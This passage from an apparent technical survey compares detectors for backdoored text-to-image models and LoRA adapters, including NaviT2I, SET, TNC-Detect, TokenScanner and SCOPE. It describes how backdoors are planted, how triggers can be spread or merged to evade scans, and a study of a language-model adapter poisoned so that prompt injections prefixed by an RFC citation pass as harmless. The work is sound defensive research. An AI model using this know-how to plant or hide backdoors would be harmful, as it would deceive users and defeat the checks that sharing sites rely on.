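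Zhai and colleagues found more direct support for this by switching between a triggered prompt and its clean version partway through a 50-step run. On both BadT2I and Rickrolling models, the image followed whichever prompt came first, even when the other was used for more of the steps.

Photo captions contain about six content words on average, so NaviT2I needs about seven passes through the network, one for the full prompt and one for each masked copy. It took 1.24 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield.

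Since NaviT2I masks one token at a time, an attacker might try to evade it by spreading the trigger over several tokens. Zhai and colleagues think this usually fails because a careful attacker makes the backdoor depend on all of the trigger's tokens, so masking any one disables it. NaviT2I's AUC was 99.9% for a two-token VillanDiffusion trigger, but 89.7% for a BadT2I backdoor triggered by the sentence "I like this photo."

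They also tried to train a backdoor whose trigger was a Bible-like writing style, but it worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated on 16.3% of clean ones. They suggest that the denoising network detects such diffuse features of a text poorly. SemBD has since made diffuse triggers work in that network by editing its cross-attention layers to respond to a scene's meaning.

NaviT2I also works on newer models that replace the U-Net with a transformer. On one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, its AUC was 99.9% for Rickrolling's target-prompt backdoor and 82.8% for its target-attribute backdoor. T2IShield could not run on it because it depends on the U-Net's attention maps, and UFID did no better than guessing.

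### Stretching the attention scores

The detectors so far either observe the network during normal generation or change the prompt. SET, the method in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, leaves the prompt alone and disturbs the network instead. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax, so that a layer's output becomes

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

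where $V$ holds the tokens' values. A small $\lambda$ spreads attention more evenly, and a large one gives nearly all of it to the strongest token. For example, if two tokens score 2 and 1, they normally receive 73% and 27% of a region's attention. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the split is 55 to 45, and with $\lambda = 7$ the first token takes 99.9%.

SET records the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and the undisturbed output $R^1$ for five factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20), at the first five denoising steps and in several layers, and joins the results into one vector. It also scales the self-attention layers, through which image regions exchange information, because this makes the disturbance spread further. Each step needs one normal pass and five disturbed ones, so a prompt takes about 30 passes. This is several times as much computation as NaviT2I needs, but less than generating one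 picture in 50 steps.

The paper's two-token example shows why a backdoor might change the response. If the tokens have scores $a$ and $b$, attention shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and single numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ as values, the output changes near $\lambda=1$ at the rate

$$\frac{dR^\lambda}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=1}=p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

A trigger increases this rate if its value is very different from the other token's. If the trigger already takes nearly all of the attention, it reduces the rate because $p_1p_2$ is almost zero. Backdoors can therefore make the response larger or smaller than usual, and a simple threshold on its size would miss one of these two cases.

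SET's answer is to learn what clean responses look like and flag anything far from them. A small network with parameters $\theta$ converts the vector of each of 1,000 clean prompts into a point $z_i$. Training then fits a sphere around a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{\theta,R}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\big(0,\;\|z_i-c\|_2^2-R^2\big)$$

The first term shrinks the radius $R$, and the second penalises clean points outside the sphere. $N$ is the number of clean prompts, and $\nu$ sets the share of them that may fall outside. A new prompt counts as triggered if its point lies outside the sphere.

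The paper also proves that the average responses of clean and triggered prompts separate for $\lambda$ close to 1. However, the proof assumes that the two groups differ in their sensitivity to scaling, which is the point in question, and SET uses factors far from 1, so the method has to be judged by its results.

Those results are strong, with an average AUC of 95.1% over five attacks and 92.9% on IBA, but they depend heavily on the settings. The 95.1% average used 1,000 clean prompts. With 800 it was 61.8%, and with 1,200 it was 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. Removing the scaling of self-attention reduced it to 33.8%, and no change to any single setting left it above 78%. A method that reliably separates triggered prompts from clean ones should not do worse than guessing when the defender adds 200 clean examples. Most likely, the researchers chose the settings by their results on these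 attacks, or training is unstable. An operator with a different model would also have no triggered prompts to tune the method with.

### Jumps between successive noise predictions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, consider an auditor who is not allowed to see the weights, because the service regards them as a trade secret. The service supplies a log of the noise predictions that it calculates anyway while making a picture. Their detector, TNC-Detect, compares neighbouring predictions:

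$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. For clean prompts, the predictions change smoothly from step to step, but a trigger causes spikes at certain steps as the predictions shift towards the target.

The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to calculate the average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and flags a prompt if any step exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$. The detector watches roughly the first 30 of the 50 steps, which gives a clean prompt 30 chances to cause a false alarm. A uniform limit of three standard deviations caused too many false alarms in the later steps, while a uniform limit of six missed backdoors in the early ones. TNC-Detect therefore varies the limit:

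$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest standard deviations among the watched steps. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations where clean predictions vary most, and 6 where they are steadiest.

The method adds almost no computation. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that it needs 8.3 steps on average, but it can clear a clean prompt only after all the watched steps, so the average presumably covers only flagged prompts. They also acknowledge that a service may fear someone could use the logs to copy its model. They suggest processing the logs in a sealed hardware environment, which they have not built.

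TNC-Detect's average AUC over five attacks was 90.8%, against 84.4% for NaviT2I in the same tests. The largest difference was on a personalization attack made with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, where TNC-Detect had an AUC of 81.3% and NaviT2I 65.8%. The spikes for this backdoor came mainly in the middle or later steps, while NaviT2I checks only the first. This is direct evidence that checking the first step isn't always enough. Zhai and colleagues found an AUC of 99.8% for NaviT2I on a personalization attack with the trigger "* car", so the weakness may be limited to certain versions of the attack.

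Knowing which steps are abnormal also helps with repair. Wang, Gu and colleagues took one flagged prompt, had a language model write 100 longer versions of it, and fine-tuned the backdoored model only on the affected denoising steps. A clean model generated pictures of what the prompts should produce. Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 85% to 1.5%, with little change in the quality of ordinary pictures.

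### Why the same detector gets different scores

The four groups tested each other's detectors on attacks with the same names, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the AUC in percent. Where a group tested several versions of an attack, the table lists results for Rickrolling's target-prompt version and the one-token versions of VillanDiffusion and BadT2I.

| Detector | Tested by | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
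|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (CDA) | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 99.6 | 95.8 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | Zhai and colleagues | 94.1 | 92.6 | 62.1 | 57.8 | – |
| T2IShield (CDA) | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | Wang, Gu and colleagues | – | 85.9 | 51.4 | 50.1 | – |
| DAA-S | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 99.8 | 99.5 | 61.3 | 80.2 | 97.5 |
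| DAA-S | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| NaviT2I | Zhai and colleagues | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 85.5 | – |
| NaviT2I | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| NaviT2I | Wang, Gu and colleagues | – | 100 | 95.4 | 74.8 | – |
| SET | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| TNC-Detect | Wang, Gu and colleagues | – | 100 | 96.7 | 80.4 | – |

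The groups broadly agree on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, two attacks that change the whole image, although the backdoored models they tested were not identical. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, implanted VillanDiffusion as a rank-4 LoRA trained on captions of faces.

BadT2I has several versions, which explains part of the disagreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the version that replaces an object, whereas Zhai and colleagues used the one that adds a patch. This difference cannot explain why CDA scores 99.8% in the SET researchers' test and between 50% and 62% in the other three. Zhai and colleagues and the SET researchers both used 1,000 photo captions, half of them triggered, on the same base model, so the likely cause is a difference between their backdoored models. Since the other three groups found CDA weak, the SET researchers' copy probably had an unusually conspicuous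 backdoor, which would also raise the other detectors' scores in that column.

The choice of test prompts can affect detection scores for EvilEdit. Zhai and colleagues used captions that all mentioned the target object, with and without the trigger, and kept only triggered prompts that set off the backdoor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also discarded failed attacks, and made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one. In the SET tests, the triggered prompts all mentioned a cat, while the clean ones were random captions. A detector could respond to the subject of the prompt instead of the trigger, which could raise or lower its score. Any triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor would also have looked normal inside the network and counted as misses.

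CDA's AUC of 5.5% on IBA is far below the 50% expected from guessing because CDA ranked nearly every triggered prompt as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 94.5%. IBA's penalty may have overshot in that model, making triggered prompts look more normal than clean ones. A method like SET can benefit from such an overshoot because it flags deviations in either direction.

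A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold it uses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also report F1 scores, which are high only when precision and TPR are both high. On IBA, T2IShield's FTT test had an AUC of 94% but an F1 score of 0.7%, because its scores ranked the prompts well but its fixed threshold caught almost none of the triggered ones. SET learns its boundary from each suspect model, but it had a similar problem, with an AUC of 92.9% and only 64.9% of IBA prompts classified correctly. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a service that has to accept or reject each prompt.

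Each newly proposed detector had the highest average in its own paper. NaviT2I averaged 96% in the tests by Zhai and colleagues but about 85% in the other two groups' tests, which used a different mix of attacks. The lower figure is a better guide to what an operator can expect. No detector had an AUC above 86% on EvilEdit in any test.

### A prompt without the trigger reveals nothing

Like every input-level method, these detectors can find a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. An inspector could in principle search for the trigger by running a fast detector on every token in the vocabulary. At DAA-S's 0.41 seconds per prompt, 49,400 tokens would take about 5.6 hours. If 5% of clean tokens caused a false alarm, rendering pictures for those 2,470 or so tokens would take another 5.5 hours at eight seconds each. The total of 11 hours is a tenth of the time needed to render pictures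 for every token, but it is still too slow for a large sharing site. The search would also miss the same triggers as any other one-token scan.

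## Scanning the vocabulary through an adapter's weight change

Generating images for every token in the vocabulary takes about 110 hours per model, or about 11 hours if DAA is used first to narrow down the tokens. An adapter can be scanned much faster because its file contains the weight change $\Delta W$ and the base model is public. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by a token's embedding gives the adapter's effect on that token inside a cross-attention layer, without denoising.

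TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, scans the whole vocabulary through an adapter's weight change in 0.4 to 3.4 seconds. It gives a verdict on the adapter and a ranked list of candidate triggers, which an inspector can check by generating a few images.

### Why the trigger gets the largest response

The method relies on the way gradient descent builds up $\Delta W$ during training. A cross-attention layer turns a token's embedding $h$ into a key by computing $Wh$, and the same argument applies to values. For one token in one training prompt, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

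$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,h^\top, \qquad g=\frac{\partial L}{\partial (Wh)}$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of $g\,h^\top$ from the weights, which has the strongest effect on inputs that point the same way as $h$ and none on inputs perpendicular to it. Adapter training changes $B$ and $A$ instead of $W$, but the gradient for $A$ is $(B^\top g)\,h^\top$, so every step still adds a multiple of $h^\top$ to each row of $A$.

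Suppose the trigger appears in $N$ training prompts. CLIP gives it a slightly different embedding in each one, because the embedding depends on the words before it. The embedding in prompt $n$ is therefore an average $\bar h$ plus a remainder $r_n$ that depends on the context. With learning rate $\eta$, the trigger's total contribution is roughly

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n\Big)\bar h^\top \;-\; \eta\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n r_n^\top$$

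TokenScanner's premise is that the first term dominates. This requires the context to change the trigger's embedding only a little, or in ways that mostly cancel out. The vectors $g_n$ must also point in similar directions, which is likely because every triggered prompt has the same target. The adapter's response to any token with embedding $h$ is then

$$\|\Delta W h\|_2 \approx \eta N\,\|\bar g\|_2\,|\bar h^\top h|$$

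where $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_n$. The response grows with the number of triggered prompts and with the similarity between $h$ and the trigger's average embedding. If the trigger is in 30 of 100 captions and "beach" is in three, the trigger collects ten times as many gradients. The gradients for "beach" are also likely to be small, since the base model can already draw one.

The assumption about context holds exactly for a trigger at the start of the prompt, because no earlier words can change its embedding. It is weakest for a trigger at the end of long, varied captions.

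Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, use an idealised version of the same structure. Their aim is to identify adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating images. They write the weight change as

$$\Delta W = \gamma\,w\,a^\top$$

where $a$ is the input that activates the change, $w$ is what the change adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. They analyse $w$ to find out what an adapter draws. On 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a simple classifier used these output directions to identify which of seven kinds of subject each adapter had learned, with an average AUC of 97.6%. TokenScanner looks for the tokens that match $a$, so it searches for the trigger where Africa and colleagues search for the content.

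The derivation does not apply to PoisonLoRA's task injection, because the attack edits the key and value weights directly and uses no training images. The edit should still produce a large response. Chen and colleagues say it makes the layer process a secret key as if it were a prohibited word and leaves the layer's output for other prompts unchanged, so the weight change must strongly affect the secret key's embedding and have little effect on most others.

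The derivation also applies to a harmless adapter's activation word, since the word may appear in every caption and its gradients add up too. The detector therefore has to determine whether a large response is unusual for an adapter.

### From token scores to a verdict

TokenScanner puts each token $v$ into fixed prompt templates and takes its embedding $h_v$ from the base model's text encoder. Its score for the denoising network is

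$$S_{\text{UNet}}(v)=\underset{\ell\in\Lambda}{\text{median}}\;\Big(\|\Delta W_{K,\ell}\,h_v\|_2\cdot\|\Delta W_{V,\ell}\,h_v\|_2\Big)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of cross-attention layers and $K$ and $V$ mark the changes to the key and value matrices. Because the two lengths are multiplied, a token scores highly only if the adapter changes both its key and its value. The median prevents a few unusual layers from deciding the score.

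A backdoor such as Rickrolling, which is only in the text encoder, leaves $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ at zero. TokenScanner therefore has a second score, the distance between the token's embeddings in the adapted encoder ($h_v^A$) and the base encoder ($h_v^b$):

$$S_{\text{TE}}(v)=\|h_v^A-h_v^b\|_2$$

Most of this takes little computation. For a rank-8 adapter that changes the keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, scanning the whole vocabulary requires about 20 billion multiplications for the matrix products, which a modern graphics card can do in under a second. The base model's embeddings are the same for every adapter, so a sharing site needs to compute them only once. If the adapter changes the text encoder, the scan must also run the changed encoder on every token, which probably explains the slower scans.

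The next step combines the denoising network's token scores into one score for the adapter. TokenScanner adds up the $a$ highest scores and divides by the sum of the $4a$ highest:

$$R_a=\frac{\text{sum of the top } a \text{ scores}}{\text{sum of the top } 4a \text{ scores}}$$

By default, $a$ is 5, so the ratio compares the top five tokens with the top 20. It is 0.25 if the top 20 scores are all equal and approaches 1 if a few tokens have nearly all of the total.

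Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, $a=1$, and the key and value responses both have length 9 for the trigger, 3 for a related token, and 1 for each of two unrelated tokens. Multiplying the lengths gives scores of 81, 9, 1 and 1, so the ratio is $81/92 = 0.88$, compared with 0.25 if all four tokens had the same score. The key responses alone would give $9/14 = 0.64$, so the multiplication makes a concentrated response stand out more.

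The ratio does not depend on the overall size of the weight change, because doubling $\Delta W$ multiplies every score by four. An attacker therefore cannot lower the ratio by scaling down the whole adapter and telling users to turn up its strength.

A ratio of 0.88 still means little on its own, because a harmless character adapter could also have a high ratio. TokenScanner compares the adapter's score with those of benign reference adapters and flags the adapter if it is above the 90th percentile. For example, it flags an adapter that scores higher than 186 of 200 reference adapters, which puts it at the 93rd percentile.

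### Results on backdoored and public adapters

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters from seven attack settings, including VillanDiffusion, Rickrolling and PoisonLoRA, and 840 benign adapters shared by real users. The AUC was 95.96%. At the 90th-percentile threshold, the detector caught 811 backdoored adapters (a TPR of 96.55%) and wrongly flagged 92 benign ones (an FPR of 10.95%). This threshold should give an FPR close to 10% if the benign test adapters resemble the reference adapters.

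The scan ranked the trigger first for 89.40% of the backdoored adapters (Hit@1) and among the top five candidates for 99.40% (Hit@5), or 835 of 840. At least 24 of the 29 backdoored adapters that the scan failed to flag therefore had their trigger in the top five, so an inspector who generated images with those candidates anyway would probably have found the backdoor.

Most of the misses came from VillanDiffusion, where the TPR was 80%. That is 24 misses among 120 adapters, compared with five among the 720 adapters in the other six settings. When Liu and Zhang replaced the ratio with the highest single token score, or with the average of the top five, the TPR for VillanDiffusion rose to 100%. The responses must therefore have been large but spread over too many tokens for the ratio to stand out. The trigger's position may contribute to this spread, since VillanDiffusion adds its text at the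 end of a caption, where the context varies most.

Liu and Zhang nevertheless kept the ratio. They had trained the VillanDiffusion adapters on much more data than was used for the public adapters, and more data produces larger responses, as the factor $N$ in the derivation predicts. A detector based on the highest score could therefore have separated the two groups by training-set size. On a sharing site, such a detector would tend to flag harmless adapters trained on large sets and miss backdoored ones trained on small sets. Using the ratio removes this confound, which lowers the TPR from 100% to 80% but makes the result more believable.

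To check for other shortcuts, they trained 120 benign adapters for each setting except task injection, which has no training run to copy. These adapters used the same configuration as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor objective. With the thresholds unchanged, the detector flagged none of them. This is strong evidence that it responds to the backdoor and not to the rank, learning rate or other training settings.

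The 0% FPR on the matched controls does not mean that the FPR would be close to zero in practice, because the controls are much more uniform than the public adapters, whose makers used many kinds of captions, training settings and activation words. The gap between 0% and the 11% on public adapters suggests that this variety causes the false alarms, although Liu and Zhang do not break them down by cause.

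### Why neighbouring tokens also set off the backdoor

Liu and Zhang found many of the trigger's neighbours among the highest-scoring tokens, often words with similar meanings, spellings or word forms.

These neighbours score highly, and can also set off the backdoor, because the response formula contains $|\bar h^\top h|$, which falls gradually as $h$ moves away from the trigger's embedding. For embeddings of the same length, a token whose cosine similarity to the trigger is 0.9 gets 90% of the trigger's response in both the keys and the values. Its score is the product of the two, so it gets 81% of the trigger's score. At a cosine of 0.5, it gets 25%.

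Low rank probably widens the neighbourhood. Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which lets through gradual changes and blocks abrupt ones. They say this limit also made ordinary poisoned training fail on "cool car".

Neighbourhoods help the search most when a trigger has several tokens. The vocabulary has no single entry for such a trigger, but it does contain the trigger's fragments and tokens with similar embeddings. One pass over single tokens can therefore find many longer triggers.

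In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained language-model adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take over a language model. The backdoor made them classify an attack as harmless if the text began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation in the style used for internet standards. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated the backdoor 96% of the time. Citations of other authorities, such as ISO or NIST, activated it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same structure.

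The adapter had learned something closer to "RFC" than to "technical citations", the neighbourhood a person might expect. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor became tied to the word "per". With a longer trigger made of common words, the adapter learned a combination that no other kind of test phrase could activate.

This is a problem for a defender who has to choose test phrases in advance. Lelle's detector used a fixed list of 21 phrases and separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly when the list included RFC citations, even if the exact trigger was missing. Without RFC citations, its AUC fell to between 91% and 93%. TokenScanner avoids this guesswork by scoring every token, including "RFC" and "per".

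Weak backdoors generalised less to similar triggers. With 20 poisoned examples, Lelle's original trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations only 26%. With 25 examples, the original worked 100% of the time and the others 92%. If image adapters behave the same way, an attacker who accepts an unreliable backdoor would leave fewer similar triggers for a scan to find.

A backdoor can also shift the text encoder's embeddings of prompts related to its target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a Rickrolling backdoor whose trigger makes pictures black-and-white. Even without the trigger, prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures sometimes produced colour ones. On average, the backdoor had moved the embeddings of these prompts 9.4 times as far as those of neutral prompts. For a backdoor with a dog as its target, the ratio was only 1.5.

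Words related to the target could therefore score highly in TokenScanner's text-encoder scan without being triggers. They should rarely displace the real trigger from the top of the list, since prompts containing the trigger moved even further. An inspector who finds "grayscale" or "monochrome" among the candidates has a clue to what the backdoor makes the model draw. Chen and Zhu studied fully fine-tuned encoders, so the effect may differ in adapters.

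### When the signal spreads over hundreds of tokens

A wide neighbourhood can also keep the ratio from revealing a backdoor. Liu and Zhang ran TokenScanner on adapters for Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two image models that use transformers instead of a U-Net. They tested Rickrolling with a Cyrillic and a Greek o, and PoisonLoRA's task injection with the secret keys "sks" and "pass=9071". With $a=5$, the detector caught every backdoored adapter at an FPR of 10% and ranked the trigger in the top five every time, except for "pass=9071".

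With that key, more than 900 tokens had high scores. The key combines a common word, a symbol and digits, so it may have many related tokens in the vocabulary, while a short, meaningless string such as "sks" has fewer. When Liu and Zhang raised $a$ to 1,000, the TPR returned to 100%.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that the tokens with high scores each score 20 and all the others score 1:

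| Tokens with high scores | Ratio with $a=5$ | Ratio with $a=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

With $a=5$, the 900-token backdoor looks the same as no backdoor, because the top five tokens score no higher than the next 15. With $a=1{,}000$, the five-token backdoor is nearly undetectable.

Liu and Zhang say that $a$ may need adjusting for each model architecture. The results suggest it also depends on the trigger, since "sks" and "pass=9071" needed different values for the same attack. The restored TPR of 100% shows that the signal was present, but it does not show that a defender, who does not know the trigger, would have chosen the right value of $a$.

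A sharing site could calculate the ratio for several values of $a$ and flag an adapter if any ratio is unusually high. Each extra test adds false alarms, which the site can offset by raising the thresholds. With two values of $a$ and both thresholds at the 95th percentile, the combined FPR would be at most about 10% on adapters like the references. The extra tests would add almost no time to the scan, because all the ratios use the same token scores.

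### What the reference adapters contribute

TokenScanner sets its threshold using only benign adapters, so it doesn't require examples of any particular attack. However, the reference set must resemble the adapters that the site receives.

Lelle also built a detector that uses only the weights and measures how much the size of the update varies between layers. It separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32 when each rank had its own threshold, but the threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Moving from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion reduced the AUC from 100% to 65%, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did in the larger model.

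*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also uses only the weights, and reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters for three families of language models, but leaves larger differences between training and test adapters to future work. TokenScanner's ratio should transfer better than a raw size because it cancels the overall scale of the update, but the need for a different $a$ shows that transfer is still a problem.

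A site would therefore need a reference set for each base model. Liu and Zhang's main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is no longer typical everywhere. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform and found that 68.7% were for FLUX models, 18.5% for SDXL and only 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The proportions may be different on art sites such as Civitai, but a defender can't assume that results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 apply to most new uploads.

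The reference adapters also have to be clean, which nobody can guarantee for files from a public site. A few backdoored references would do little harm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references were backdoored and all had very high scores. A threshold at the 90th percentile would then leave 80 of the 980 benign references above it instead of 98, so the detector would flag slightly fewer adapters. If more than 100 were backdoored, the threshold would fall among the backdoored adapters' scores, and the detector would start to miss similar adapters.

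### Triggers and adapters outside the test

The model-level test did not include triggers with no characteristic token, such as the sentence structure in *Trigger without Trace* or the scenes Chen, Jiang and colleagues use in SemBD. Like any one-token scan, TokenScanner never puts a whole scene into a prompt. Individual words from the scene might still raise the response, but the scan's premise gives no reason to expect a response strong enough to stand out.

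TokenScanner's score for the denoising network also misses adapters that leave the key and value matrices unchanged, because the score is then zero for every token. Of the adapters whose changed layers Africa and colleagues could identify, 20.5% were of this kind, changing only feed-forward or projection layers. A site should treat an all-zero result as "not scanned" rather than as evidence that the adapter is clean. The text-encoder score would still work if the adapter changed the encoder, as about half of the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records did.

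The scan is also harder to apply to FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embeddings, so the scan needs only one embedding per token. FLUX processes text and image together, and the text vectors change as they pass through its blocks. A scan would therefore have to follow each token through the network or use a rougher estimate from the first blocks. Hunyuan-DiT and SANA keep a separate cross-attention step, so the good results on those two models do not establish that the method would work on FLUX.

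Merging adapters could make the ratio miss a backdoor even without a new kind of trigger. If a user combined four adapters and each had five tokens with equally high scores, the top five tokens would hold only a quarter of the top-20 total, the same as in an adapter with no concentrated response. PoisonLoRA survives repeated merging, so a merged file could carry a working backdoor. The ranked list would be more useful than the ratio, because the trigger would still be among the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

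None of the seven settings involved an attacker trying to avoid this scan. The "pass=9071" backdoor got past the default setting by accident, so one designed to do so is a reasonable concern. Spreading the response over more tokens would make a backdoor easier to notice, because each additional neighbour is another word that an ordinary user might type. How far an attacker could spread the response before somebody noticed is an open question.

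## Finding whole prompts that an adapter has learned

TokenScanner scores one token at a time, but what an adapter has learned may only show up when several words are used together. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* introduces SCOPE, which searches for a whole prompt of up to nine words and phrases. SCOPE also has a slightly different purpose, as it is meant for sharing sites where uploaders may hide what an adapter was made to draw, such as a real person's face.

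Sites that host adapters depend heavily on what uploaders tell them. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected the descriptions of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no activation word.

SCOPE needs only the adapter and its base model. It returns a prompt and the pictures that the prompt produces, which a reviewer can compare with the adapter's page. A harmless character adapter's activation word therefore causes no false alarm, because the returned prompt should produce the advertised character.

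### The inputs that a weight change responds to

The search uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top$$

Each piece has an input direction $v_j$ (a right singular vector), an output direction $u_j$ and a strength $\sigma_j$. The input directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The size of the adapter's response to an embedding $h$ is then

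$$\|\Delta W h\|_2^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top h)^2$$

Suppose a weight change has two pieces, with strengths 10 and 1. An embedding of length 1 along $v_1$ produces a response of 10, one along $v_2$ produces a response of 1, and one perpendicular to both produces none. The directions with the greatest strengths show which inputs the adapter mainly learned to respond to. Africa and colleagues' idealised weight change, $\gamma\,w\,a^\top$, has only one piece.

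SCOPE takes the two strongest input directions of each matrix and scales every embedding to length 1, written $\hat h$. The alignment score is

$$g(h)=(v_1^\top \hat h)^2\,(v_2^\top \hat h)^2$$

The score multiplies the two terms, so it favours embeddings that match both directions. An embedding with a cosine of 0.6 to each direction scores 0.13, while one with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.008. TokenScanner measures the full length of the response, so it would rank these two embeddings in the opposite order for a weight change dominated by $v_1$.

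SCOPE calculates the score only for matrices whose input depends on the text alone: those in the text encoder and those that produce the cross-attention keys and values. It sorts them into three groups: the text encoder, the first half of the U-Net, which compresses the image, and the second half, which expands it. Calculating the score requires no denoising, so SCOPE can try a very large number of prompts before it generates any images.

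### Building prompts without rendering

Names often aren't single tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, so SCOPE first joins fragments into words. For each group of matrices, it finds the 30 highest-scoring word beginnings and pairs each with every fragment that can end a word. It also adds a middle fragment to the best pairs, so a joined word has at most three fragments. SCOPE keeps a joined word as a candidate only if it scores at least as high as its best fragment alone.

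SCOPE ranks the joined words against the whole words in the vocabulary. It also scores 3,000 common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts. Each group gets a pool of 30 words and 20 phrases, and a prompt contains three entries from each pool. Even ignoring word order, that allows about 7.5 trillion prompts.

SCOPE encodes complete prompts and averages the alignment scores of their entries, because an entry that scores well alone may score badly once other words come before it. Taking the three best entries from each pool is therefore a poor shortcut.

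SCOPE uses an evolutionary search to look for the prompts with the highest average. It starts with 48 prompts. In each of 100 generations, it swaps entries between the better prompts and changes some entries at random. Every three generations it also takes up to four of the best prompts and tries every possible replacement for each entry. To stop the population from filling up with near-copies, SCOPE groups prompts that share at least six of their nine entries and lets only the best in each group compete.

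Three separate runs produce the shortlist. The prompts look odd because the score does not reward grammar. For an adapter trained on Brad Pitt, the best prompt included "braddepitt" and other strings built around his name. For one trained on a watercolour style, the best prompt combined "watercolour" with descriptions of forests.

### Rendering with and without the adapter

SCOPE then renders each shortlisted prompt five times with the adapter and five times without it, using matched random seeds. Both images in a pair start from the same noise, so the difference between them doesn't come from different starting noise.

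At the stated settings, the shortlist has at most 48 prompts, or 480 pictures. At two seconds each, as in the earlier estimates, generating them would take up to 16 minutes on one card. This excludes the search itself, and SCOPE lists runtime measurement as future work.

SCOPE embeds the pictures with CLIP and discards any prompt whose five pictures are less alike with the adapter than without it. Like UFID, it measures likeness by average pairwise similarity, but its comparison is fairer because it judges each prompt against the base model's pictures for that prompt instead of applying one threshold to every prompt.

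The remaining prompts get a final score with two parts. Let $y_A^r(p)$ be the embedding of the picture for prompt $p$ and seed $r$ with the adapter, and $y_B^r(p)$ the same without it. With $M$ prompts left and $R=5$ seeds, the score of prompt $p_i$ is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{(M-1)R}\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{r} y_A^r(p_i)^\top y_A^r(p_j)}_{\text{agreement}}\;+\;0.5\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{MR}\sum_{j}\sum_{r}\Big(1-y_A^r(p_i)^\top y_B^r(p_j)\Big)}_{\text{distance from the base model}}$$

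Agreement is high if the other prompts make the adapter draw similar pictures. Distance is high if the base model draws nothing like them for any of the prompts. In this invented example, two prompts draw the same woman and a third draws something else entirely:

| Prompt (invented) | Agreement | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a woman with red hair | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B: the same woman | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
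| C: a glowing spiral | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

SCOPE returns prompt B. The spiral is furthest from anything the base model draws, but it loses because no other prompt leads to it.

### How close the prompts come to the hidden concept

The researchers measured success by discrepancy, which is 1 minus the average CLIP similarity between ten pictures from the returned prompt and the average of ten reference pictures made with the adapter's true trigger. In these tests, "trigger" means the word used in training, which for most adapters is just the activation word. A discrepancy of zero is a perfect match, and they counted anything up to 0.3 as a success.

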